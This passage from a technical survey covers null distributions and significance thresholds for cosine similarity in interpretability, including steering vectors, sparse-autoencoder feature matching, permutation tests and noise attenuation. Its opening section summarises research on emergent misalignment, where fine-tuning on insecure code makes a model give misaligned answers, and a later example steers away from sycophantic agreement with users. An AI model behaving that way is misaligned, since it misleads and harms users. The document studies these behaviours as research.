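Taking cosines between real activations and randomly generated isotropic directions can't test whether 1/√d is the right scale for cosines between activations. The mean squared cosine is 1/d whenever one of the two vectors is isotropic, so the simulation would give a root-mean-square cosine of 1/√d even if all the activations lay along a single line.

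*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) includes such a check. The paper investigates why fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. For each of 195 probes, Nadaf computes the gradient of the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, then takes its cosine with the first update that fine-tuning would make to the weights. These vectors have one coordinate for each of P trained parameters, so the isotropic null has a standard deviation of 1/√P. A random vector of +1s and −1s gave cosines with a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶, which implies P ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰, about the actual number of trained parameters.

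The agreement is a useful test of the arithmetic, because each cosine is the small remainder of about ten billion terms that mostly cancel. It is not evidence about how gradients are distributed, since a random sign vector has the direction matrix I/P and would have produced the same agreement for any gradients. The mean of the 195 cosines was 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, and its 95% interval excludes zero. This does not necessarily count against the null, because the cosines all use the same random vector, and anything the gradients have in common shifts their values together.

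Nadaf bases the main claims on a difference between two datasets rather than on this null. The first update on insecure code had an average cosine of 0.019 with the gradients, more than 2,000 standard deviations from zero. But the cosine was higher for the first update on harmless chat (0.024) and on insecure code with mismatched prompts and answers (0.032). Nadaf concludes that the absolute level carries no information about misalignment, and therefore compares insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The difference in cosine is only 0.0014, but it was positive in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and a sign-flip test gave p = 0.0001.

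Another comparison in the same work shows how much a null built from matched random adapters can differ from the isotropic one. Three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had activation shifts with a similarity of 0.90. The isotropic floor is 0.014 (1/√5120), but random adapters (small sets of extra weights, like those used in the fine-tuning) gave 0.11 after the same processing, and Nadaf uses this higher value as the baseline. The headline figure for the "persona" subspaces, which overlap between domains 657 times as much as random subspaces would, is less informative. Subspaces built by the same recipe for writing style overlap about 1,000 times as much as random ones, and those for topic about 580 times. Nadaf recognises that these overlaps can't show that persona is distinct from style, and instead measures how much of the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace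 (18%).

### Relabelling

Shuffling the labels and refitting is the most direct way to simulate meaningless labels. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) does this for directions that predict emotional ratings from word embeddings in two languages. It repeatedly shuffles the ratings within each language, refits both directions and computes their cosine. The procedure requires no formula for the covariance, and it accounts for any penalty on the weights.

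The same work also tests the opposite hypothesis, that the two directions are identical. It pools the words from both languages, splits the pool at random, and fits a direction to each half. The cosines between the two halves' directions are close to 1, and an observed cosine well below them is evidence that the original directions differ. A cosine of 0.6 could be significant in both tests, which would mean the directions are related but not the same.

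Shuffling must preserve the structure the data would have under the null. *ParaGeo* (2026), which studies how tone and manner of speaking appear in speech features, shuffles labels only among recordings of the same sentence, so that differences between sentences aren't mistaken for an effect of the labels. The observed mean cosine was 0.285, while the 1,000 shuffled datasets averaged 0.017, with 95% of them below 0.031. Each sentence also needs its own random shuffle, because applying one permutation to all of them would only rename the labels. If two steering vectors share a neutral set, every shuffled pair should share one too, or the null will lack the positive mean that sharing creates.

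A direction fitted to scrambled labels can be much harder to beat than a covariance-matched random direction. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint naming a wrong answer, and fitted directions that encode which answer the hint named. In the strongest case, intervening along the fitted direction had a larger effect than intervening along a covariance-matched random direction in all three repetitions. But directions fitted by the same pipeline to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The comparison with random directions therefore showed only that fitting a direction to this data produces an influential one.

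### Mismatched pairs

When two vectors are computed from the same text, such as activations at two layers or in two models, a researcher can build a null distribution by pairing vectors from different texts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this null to compare representations across models. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of vectors are independent, each with its own distribution. The method works with any similarity statistic, and the resulting threshold is valid at any sample size as long as every pairing of the samples is equally likely under the null.

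If the researcher reports the highest similarity across several layers, the null distribution has to include the same selection. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each permutation to all layers together and then takes the maximum, as it does for the real data.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both the isotropic and the mismatched null. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to the running total that passes through the network, and the paper measures the cosine between the vectors that adjacent layers add for the same token. In five of seven model families, this cosine was typically negative, averaging about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one added. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines have one peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip at −0.1. The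 paper counts cosines at or below −0.1 as corrections.

Under the isotropic null for d = 4096, the standard deviation is 0.0156, so a cosine of −0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations below zero. For the second null, Patrawala and colleagues paired one layer's vector for one token with the next layer's vector for a different token, from layer 4 to layer 20. These cosines have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.0327, so −0.1 is 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. A typical correction of −0.2 is 6.0 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 12.8 under the isotropic null, so the effect remains but is a little under half as large in standard deviations.

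A standard deviation of 0.0327 is what about 940 equally varying dimensions would produce. Patrawala and colleagues also report that 500 to 800 principal components hold 80% of the variance, whereas perfectly isotropic vectors in 4,096 dimensions would need 3,277. Unlike the mismatched cosines, this comparison exaggerates the anisotropy, because they computed the components from 4,096 tokens. With as many samples as coordinates, random matrix theory implies that even isotropic vectors would seem to need only about 1,600 components.

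The cosines between mismatched tokens average near zero over these layers, so the opposition between consecutive layers depends on the token. If each layer were subtracting a constant vector that the previous layer always adds, mismatched tokens would have negative cosines too.

It also matters that the null came from the vectors under study. Raw activations in this model have a PR below 10 because of a massive coordinate, so a null built from them would have a plug-in standard deviation above 0.3. A cosine of −0.2 would then be less than one standard deviation from zero.

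Patrawala and colleagues point out that both nulls assume independent layers, but the architecture guarantees dependence because each layer's input is a sum that includes the previous layer's output. Rejecting independence is therefore expected and doesn't establish what causes the opposition. Their stronger evidence is that the pattern is absent early in training and develops later, and that scaling up one layer's contribution makes the next layer's correction grow roughly in proportion.

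Mismatching pairs can change more than a researcher intends. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether 46 image models represent changes such as "two to three" by a consistent direction, both within one kind of image (dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres) and across kinds. Their real pairs always come from a single kind of image, but their baseline draws random pairs from all the images pooled. With four equally large kinds, three quarters of those random pairs would mix two kinds, so the baseline differences would mostly reflect the contrast between kinds, such as fingers and handwritten digits. Random pairs from within one kind would match the real pairs more closely. The finding that nearly all models have a consistent direction within each kind (at least 97.8% of cases in most concepts) would probably hold with that baseline,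 since the cosines for counting are 0.45 or more. Some weaker results across kinds, with cosines around 0.05, might not.

### Flipping the signs of pairs

*SteerCheck* compares isotropic, principal-component and sign-flipped directions, using one steering vector as the test case. The vector comes from layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Each of 128 pairs contains a truthful response and one that goes along with a user's mistake, and the vector is the average difference between their activations. The study drew 320 directions from each family and scaled them so that each disturbed the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount. It then measured how far each shifted the model towards truthful answers. The steering vector's own effect was 4.23.

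| Family | SD of cosine with the steering vector | Cosines of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws with a larger effect than the vector | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Sign-flipped | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

The first standard deviation is again 1/√5120. The second is 0.338, and setting its square equal to s/k with k = 8 gives s ≈ 0.91, so roughly nine tenths of the steering vector's squared length lies in the eight directions along which activations vary most.

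*SteerCheck*'s diagnostic A predicts the spread of the third, in which a vector with random signs can be more closely related to the original than one might expect. Let d₁, …, d_n be the paired differences, d̄ their average, and u the unit vector along d̄.

1. A flipped vector is (1/n)Σεᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss.
2. Its component along u is (1/n)Σεᵢ(dᵢ·u). This has mean zero and variance Σ(dᵢ·u)²/n².
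3. Its expected squared length is Σ|dᵢ|²/n², because the cross terms average to zero.
4. Treating the length as constant, the standard deviation of the cosine is the square root of the ratio:

A = √(Σ(dᵢ·u)² / Σ|dᵢ|²).

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs doesn't make flipped vectors less aligned with the original. For this steering vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Across 21 sets of paired activations from two related model series, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075.

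To see where the alignment comes from, split each difference into the average and a remainder, dᵢ = d̄ + eᵢ. The flipped vector is then d̄ times the average sign, plus an average of randomly signed remainders. With 128 pairs the average sign is typically about ±0.09, so flipping shrinks the shared component a great deal. But it shrinks the remainders by the same factor, and dividing by the length restores both. In the extreme case where all the differences are identical, every flipped vector is a positive or negative multiple of the original (or zero), and A = 1. In terms of C, the covariance of the remainders,

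A² = (|d̄|² + uᵀCu) / (|d̄|² + tr C).

So A is large when the pairs agree strongly, when the remainders vary mostly along the same direction, or both. Well-matched pairs cancel irrelevant variation and reduce tr C. This makes the steering vector more precise and can also make the flipped vectors more similar to it.

The test is still valid despite this alignment. A sign-flip test is valid if, under the null, swapping the two members of any pair leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The observed vector is then one of 2ⁿ equally probable versions, so its effect has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%, even if the versions point in similar directions. But the alignment does limit what the test can detect. All four flipped vectors with a larger effect than the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. They are near-copies of the steering vector, so the fact that they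 work equally well is hardly evidence against it. With two fewer of them, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.009 and the vector would have passed at the preregistered 1% level.

The isotropic comparison has a different weakness. In *SteerCheck*'s pooled data, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 already had 73% of the steering vector's effect, and those with a cosine of 0.5 had 85%. Beating nearly perpendicular directions is therefore compatible with a very large set of other directions doing most of the same work. (The steering vector also failed a stricter requirement concerning the questions on which it worked worst, against all three families, though the power of that test is unknown.)

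Flipping has more severe consequences when comparing two steering vectors by cosine. Let w be the second vector, scaled to length 1 and held fixed, and let c be its observed cosine with d̄. Let f = |d̄|²/(|d̄|² + tr C) be the share of squared length due to the average.

1. By the same steps as for A, the variance of the cosine between w and a flipped vector is about (c²|d̄|² + wᵀCw)/(|d̄|² + tr C).
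2. This is at least fc².
3. So the observed cosine is at most 1/√f null standard deviations from zero.

If f is one third, no cosine can be more than 1.7 standard deviations from zero, even a cosine of 1 computed from a million pairs, because a larger true cosine also widens the null distribution. This happens because dividing by the vector's length removes the main evidence that the real vector isn't noise, which is that it is much longer than the flipped ones. The dot product with w keeps that evidence, so its z-score can reach √n, which is 11.3 for 128 pairs.

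Relabelling unpaired texts has the same problem to a smaller degree. Each shuffled group contains both kinds of text, so the difference between the true groups' means adds variance along the direction of that difference. When the groups are the same size, the added variance is a quarter of the difference's squared length, which is usually a small part of the total variance.

Another remedy is to use equal numbers of plus and minus signs, as a later experiment in *SteerCheck* does within blocks of 16 pairs. The signs then average to zero, so d̄ cancels and the null depends only on the remainders. But the real vector has all positive signs, so it can't be one of the balanced versions, and the ranking argument no longer makes the test exact.

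### A library of unrelated concepts

To test whether two real concepts are more alike than real concepts usually are, a researcher needs many other concept vectors made the same way, with the same prompts, layer, baseline and number of texts.

The mean cosine in such a library can be far from zero. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) built vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When each vector was a concept's average minus the same baseline, the mean cosine between two concepts was 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, because all the vectors shared the difference between mathematics and everything else. Against this null, a cosine of 0.7 is no evidence that two concepts are related. Subtracting the average over all the concepts brought the mean cosine to zero and made related concepts easier to tell from unrelated ones.

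A library is most useful when its vectors are precise. Zeng and colleagues recomputed each of their text and image steering vectors from random halves of its pairs, and the two versions had a cosine of at least 0.91 for all but the emotion and spatial image vectors of two models. With so little noise, the important comparison is with mismatched concepts. However, eight concepts give only a rough estimate of the null's mean and spread, and are too few to locate its 1% tail.

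If every member of a library shares a confound, such as longer texts on the positive side, the null distribution will include its effect, which is an advantage. The library won't account for a confound that only the pair under test has.

### Estimating the null variance

All these constructions produce a set of vectors, and the spread of the null has to be estimated from them. Suppose u₁, …, u_n are independent unit vectors from the null. For any two different ones, the expected squared cosine is exactly tr(M²), so

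T = the average of (uⱼ·u_k)² over all pairs with j ≠ k

is an unbiased estimate of tr(M²), for any n and any distribution. With vectors from two sources, the average of (uⱼ·v_k)² over independent pairs is unbiased for tr(M₁M₂) in the same way. If the mean cosine isn't zero, its square has to come off to give the variance.

The sample's own direction matrix M̂ has no such guarantee, because tr(M̂²) also counts each vector's cosine of 1 with itself:

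tr(M̂²) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)T.

Like the PR of a sample covariance, the estimated number of dimensions, 1/tr(M̂²), is therefore too low and cannot exceed n. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) propose a corrected estimator of the PR and find that it doesn't depend on sample size, including for activations in a large language model.

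The null distribution for steering vectors depends on Σ, not M. One way to estimate tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² is to average (xⱼ·x_k)² over distinct pairs of centred activations and divide by the average of |xⱼ|²|x_k|² over the same pairs. When the true mean is known, the numerator is unbiased for tr(Σ²) and the denominator for (tr Σ)², but a few tokens with very large activation norms can make both extremely noisy. It is safer to divide a large collection of texts into disjoint groups of the size used for the steering vector, subtract one group's average activation from another's, using each group once, and apply T to the differences. With 100,000 texts and two groups of 100 per vector, this gives 500 independent vectors. This method also captures any departure from the Gaussian limit.

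Five hundred vectors make 124,750 pairs, but not 124,750 independent ones, since each vector appears in 499 of them. The standard theory for averages over pairs gives

Var(T) ≈ 4 Var(uᵀMu)/n + 2 Var(cos²)/n².

The second term is the same as for independent pairs. The first arises because some vectors lie closer to the leading directions than others, which raises all their cosines at once. If directions are isotropic, uᵀMu equals 1/d for every u, so the first term vanishes and the pairs behave as if they were independent. For the 1/i spectrum in 1,000 dimensions, the first term dominates. In that case, 2,000 vectors form about two million pairs but determine the null variance only to within about 2.5%, roughly the precision of 3,000 independent pairs. Patrawala and colleagues plot about two million mismatched cosines per layer from 2,000 tokens, so their histograms are less precise than histograms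 of two million independent cosines would be, especially in the tails, where a few unusual tokens may supply most of the extreme values.

The simplest way to get a valid standard error is to recompute T with each text left out in turn and apply the usual jackknife formula. Leaving out whole texts, and never pairing two tokens from the same text, also accounts for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. An ordinary bootstrap needs more care because it samples vectors with replacement. About one pair in n then consists of two copies of the same vector, which have a cosine of 1. With 500 vectors and a true tr(M²) of 0.001, those copies would add 0.002 to the estimate and triple it.

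## Detecting related features: thresholds, power and many comparisons

If the cosine of two feature directions passes a threshold taken from a suitable null distribution, the directions are closer than chance would easily explain. That alone does not establish that the features are related, because people use "related" to mean several different things.

### Three meanings of "related"

Two features share a *direction* if their vectors point nearly the same way. They share a *cause* if the same inputs activate both. They share an *effect* if adding or removing either one changes the model's behaviour in the same way. A cosine tests only for a shared direction, and two features can have any one of these relations without the others.

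*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they are not active on the same input. Conversely, a feature for French text and a feature for accented letters would be active on many of the same passages even if their directions were perpendicular.

Steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's behavior even when they point in different directions. In 2024, for example, experiments on a small chat model produced hundreds of mutually perpendicular steering vectors that all made it write code. These vectors can't all have been close to a single "code direction", because the squared cosines between any fixed direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035.

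### Power

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a relation that exists. Smith and colleagues model power for drugs by assuming that signatures of related drugs have a common mean μ and covariance Σ, while a large background collection of signatures has the same covariance and its own mean. A researcher sets a threshold τ so that only a small share α of background pairs have a cosine similarity above it. Power is then the probability that two signatures from the related class have a cosine similarity above τ.

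If cosines are roughly normal, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ in the background and m₁ and s₁ within the class, then

τ = m₀ + z·s₀

power = Φ((m₁ − τ)/s₁),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (2.33 for α = 1%).

Smith and colleagues' verbal definitions are correct, but their printed formulas differ from these in two places. First, they use the error function instead of Φ, which would make the power zero when the class mean is exactly at the threshold. The power should be 50%, because half of the related pairs exceed the threshold in that case. Second, they multiply z by the background variance instead of the standard deviation. For the 1/i spectrum in 1,000 dimensions, the plug-in variance is 1/34.1, so the printed formula gives a 1% threshold of 2.33/34.1 = 0.07, which about a third of unrelated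 pairs would pass. Using the standard deviation gives a threshold of 2.33 × 0.171 = 0.40.

By coincidence, 0.07 is also the 1% threshold under the isotropic null for 1,000 dimensions. Raising the threshold to 0.40 restores the intended false positive rate but greatly reduces power. The next table uses the approximate mean and variance for vectors with a non-zero mean, and assumes the class mean is spread evenly over the principal directions.

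| d = 1,000 | Equal eigenvalues | 1/i spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Power if related pairs have a mean cosine of 0.3 | over 99.9% | about 20% |
| Mean cosine needed for 80% power | 0.10 | 0.48 |

These results apply to steering vectors because two vectors for the same concept, built from separate texts, are two draws from a class whose mean is the true difference δ. If |δ|² is 4% of the total variance of the activations, as in the earlier case, 80% power requires about six texts per group with equal eigenvalues and about 46 with the 1/i spectrum. With fewer texts than that, a cosine below the threshold is only weak evidence that the vectors are unrelated.

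A narrower null doesn't always mean more power. Smith and colleagues warn that adding features of pure noise lowers the variance of the cosine without helping to detect anything, and it can in fact do harm. Start from the isotropic case with 80% power and append 1,000 coordinates of noise with the same variance as the others. The threshold falls from 0.074 to 0.052, but the mean cosine of related pairs falls from 0.10 to 0.053, and power drops to about 50%. (Whitening, which equalises the variances already present, can increase power.)

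### Noise shrinks the cosine

Even if two concepts correspond to the same direction, noise in the estimates keeps the measured cosine below 1. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called *attenuation*, for correlations in 1904. The derivation for cosines follows.

1. Write the two measured vectors as δ₁ + ε₁ and δ₂ + ε₂, where the δs are the true directions with their lengths and the εs are independent noise with mean zero. The expected dot product is δ₁·δ₂, because the noise averages out.
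2. Define the *reliability* r of a vector as |δ|²/(|δ|² + E|ε|²), the share of its expected squared length that is not noise. The expected squared length is then |δ|²/r.
3. Treat the lengths as constant and divide:

measured cosine ≈ √(r₁r₂) × true cosine.

To estimate r, a researcher can split the texts into random halves, build a vector from each half, and take the cosine h between them. Each half has half the data and so twice the noise variance of the full set. For a half, the ratio of noise to signal is (1 − h)/h. For the full set it is (1 − h)/(2h), which gives

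r = 2h/(1 + h).

A split-half cosine of 0.5 implies r ≈ 0.67, so the measured vectors of two identical concepts with this reliability would have a cosine of about 0.67. A measured cosine of 0.6 would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.9 (0.6 / 0.67), and a researcher who compared 0.6 with 1 would badly underestimate the similarity. The same correction gave the earlier estimate of 0.92 for Moshi's angry and surprise directions (0.60 / 0.65).

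Dividing a cosine by √(r₁r₂) to correct for unreliability doesn't make it more significant, because the null standard deviation grows by the same factor. The correction fails when the noise in the two vectors is correlated, for example when they share a neutral set. A confound that affects both halves of the data equally counts as signal, so a vector can be highly reliable and still represent the wrong thing.

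*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis, tests steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. Each steering vector is the average of 250 activation differences, each between a prompt that ends in the answer showing the behaviour and the same prompt with the other answer. In datasets where the individual differences had higher cosines with their average, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. Overall, steering backfired on about a third of questions, making the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

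Are the vectors simply noisy? The thesis compares vectors from small subsets of pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs. But the subsets came from the same 500 pairs, so the two vectors share noise and this is not a split-half test. Let q be the ratio of noise to signal in a single pair, both measured as squared length. The cosine between a vector from n of the pairs and the reference vector is then about

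√((1 + q/500)/(1 + q/n)).

With no signal, this is √(n/500), or 0.45 for 100 pairs. A cosine of 0.9 at n = 100 implies q ≈ 31. Two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.76, and two from separate sets of 250 pairs about 0.89. For most of these datasets, the vectors used for steering were therefore fairly precise, and sampling noise can't explain much of the backfiring. More likely, the differences really vary from question to question, which fits the thesis's conclusion that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

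The thesis also tested prompts that gave written instructions to show or avoid the behaviour but did not supply an answer. For most datasets, ten pairs of these prompts were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference vector, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. Repeating the same two instructions in every example adds the same difference to every pair, which is enough to make the vector reliable.

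### The best of many candidates

A threshold set for a single pair is too low for a search over many. If a researcher compares a steering vector with all 16,384 features in a dictionary and tests each at the 1% level, about 164 unrelated features will pass. A better threshold for the closest feature is the cosine that one in 16,384 unrelated features would exceed. This is 0.06 (3.84 standard deviations) under the isotropic null for d = 4096, and 0.37 if the directions behave as if they were uniform in 100 dimensions.

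| Search | Isotropic, d = 4096 | 100 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, 1% one-sided | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Best of 16,384 candidates | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Best pair between two dictionaries of 16,384 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The last row covers 268 million pairs. The level rises slowly with the number of comparisons, so an error in the effective dimension usually matters more than an error in that number.

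The effective dimension is not always enough to predict the best match. In the earlier spectrum, one direction has 10% of the variance and 9,999 others share the rest, giving a participation ratio (PR) of 99. The best of 16,384 unrelated candidates extends unusually far along the leading direction, so its cosine with the researcher's vector depends on how far that vector extends along that direction. The best cosine is about 0.25 if the researcher's vector is one standard deviation out along the leading direction, and about 0.44 if it is two.

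When several matches may be real, a researcher can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared related. The standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N, and declares the first k pairs related, where q is the tolerated rate. With q = 10%, if 100 of 16,384 candidates qualify, the cut-off is p = 0.0006. A Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, would require p = 0.000003.

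The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some forms of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, the researcher has to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 candidates. Cosines from one search are dependent because they all involve the same vector, and this dependence can have a large effect when variances are unequal. With the 1/i spectrum, about 1% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.36, but that rate is an average over many searches. If the researcher's vector lies along the first principal direction, about one in six unrelated candidates exceeds 0.36, or some 2,700 out of 16,384, while almost none do if it lies along the last.

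The remedy is to compute p-values from the null for the researcher's own vector, for example by taking its cosines with many unrelated vectors.

### Matching features between dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make such searches routine. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds when it is active, and an encoder vector, which determines the activations that switch it on. Comparing decoder vectors tests whether two features share a direction, and comparing encoder vectors roughly tests whether they share a cause.

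If features belong to the model rather than to one training run, SAEs trained from different random starting points should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine, separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They call a feature shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Fewer than half of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight, though many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret.

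Later studies report higher agreement, partly because they measure it differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only decoder vectors. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) averaged the cosines of all matched pairs and argued that high consistency is attainable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) varied the amount of training data. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes.

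| Source | SAEs compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Pythia 160M | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Llama 3 8B | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, GPT-2 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature | 75% on average |
| Song and colleagues | Several seeds, language model | Mean absolute cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |
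| Ghosh and colleagues | 5 million against 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | Strict one-to-one match | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million against 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | Strict one-to-one match | 29% |
| *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* | Two dictionary sizes, layer 1 | Cosine above 0.9 with any feature | over 80% |
| *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* | Two dictionary sizes, deeper layers | Cosine above 0.9 with any feature | 55–65% |

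A mean cosine and a match rate can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the mean would be 0.80 even though 40% of the features had no close counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean nearest cosine, the share above 0.7, and the share that meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter standard. One-to-one pairing makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues used it instead of matching each feature to its nearest neighbour, the matched sets were nearly identical.

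The best of 16,384 random candidates would reach a cosine of 0.7 by chance only if the directions behaved as if they had no more than about 24 dimensions. Chance matters much more in small synthetic tests. Song and colleagues tried to recover 16 known directions in eight dimensions, and report a mean matched cosine of 0.97 for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active, and 0.63 for a standard SAE. In eight dimensions, the nearest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers the average to roughly 0.6. The standard SAE therefore did hardly better than chance, while the TopK SAE did well above it.

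The right baseline is harder to specify for real dictionaries. Neither the activation covariance Σ nor its inverse gives the null, because training gives every feature one decoder vector, usually scaled to length 1, however much variance the feature accounts for. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares its matched cosines with those of two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size, and *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* uses random unit vectors, so both assume an isotropic null. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a feature's highest cosine with 16,384 random vectors is only about 0.14, but trained dictionaries may concentrate in fewer directions. A more realistic baseline is the set of cosines between each feature and the features in the other dictionary that are *not* its match.

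Retraining SAEs on a randomly initialised model gives a null for the whole procedure. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly, so a plausible description can't replace this check. Good reconstruction can't replace it either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept decoder vectors close to their random starting values, and the resulting SAEs explained only 6% less variance than fully trained SAEs of the same types.

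Attenuation also lowers match rates. Suppose two SAEs learn noisy versions of the same true feature, with independent errors, and each version has a cosine of 0.83 with the true feature. Their cosine with each other is about 0.83² = 0.69, so at a threshold of 0.7 they count as different features. Such noise may explain part of the rise in match rate from 2% to 29% that Ghosh and colleagues found with more data, especially since reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the reference SAE.

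Noise is only part of the explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs. About 10% of features were unstable in their main setup, and the share levelled off near 8% even with 10 billion training tokens. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the SAEs divide a shared region differently. In a synthetic test with 20 true features in a single plane, features in that plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, which is also the chance that two random directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.7. In such a case, comparing subspaces would find a relation that comparing individual features misses.

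Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested all three meanings of "related" on the same features. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired features by decoder cosine. Li removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. For changes of equal size, this means the cosine between them is at least 0.875.

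| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed, but many pairs above 0.7 failed. Li's formula for the error at the layer where the features are removed helps explain why. Let c be the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between the two features' activity across all tokens, and g the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two features add, relative to the first, is

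1 + g² − 2gcρ.

c is the cosine between the two features' decoder directions, and ρ measures how much the features activate together. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when g = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². Even if two features are active on exactly the same tokens, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. Meeting the limit requires c to be at least 0.87. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore too low to treat two features as interchangeable, even though it is far above chance.

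The formula also shows that pairs in some of Li's controls were bound to fail. None of 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors, because the closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.13 with a given feature, which leaves an error of at least 0.98 at the edited layer. SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations are a better control, because their features could in principle reflect that covariance. In the two settings where Li trained them, only one of 5,120 pairs passed, so the covariance alone doesn't explain the matches.

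In another check, Li kept every decoder vector and shuffled the encoder vectors among the features. Each pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the two features responded to different inputs, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

Predictions of which pairs would pass were wrong 23 to 34 times per setting when based on the layer error, compared with 57 to 86 times when based on the two cosines. A few pairs agreed at the edited layer but not at the output. One pair, in DINOv2, had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images. Its two features added nearly the same vectors to the same tokens, but the later layers amplified the small remaining difference.

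## Centring, standardising and whitening before comparing

Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, even though a model's later layers may amplify some of them much more than others, as they did with Li's DINOv2 pair. Researchers can change the weights by transforming vectors before comparing them. This changes both the null distribution and what a high cosine means.

### Four transformations

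*Centring* subtracts the mean activation. *Standardising* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Removing the top k directions* subtracts a vector's components along the k principal directions with the most variance. *Whitening* keeps every principal direction but divides the component along each one by its standard deviation. This multiplies the centred vector by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance the identity.

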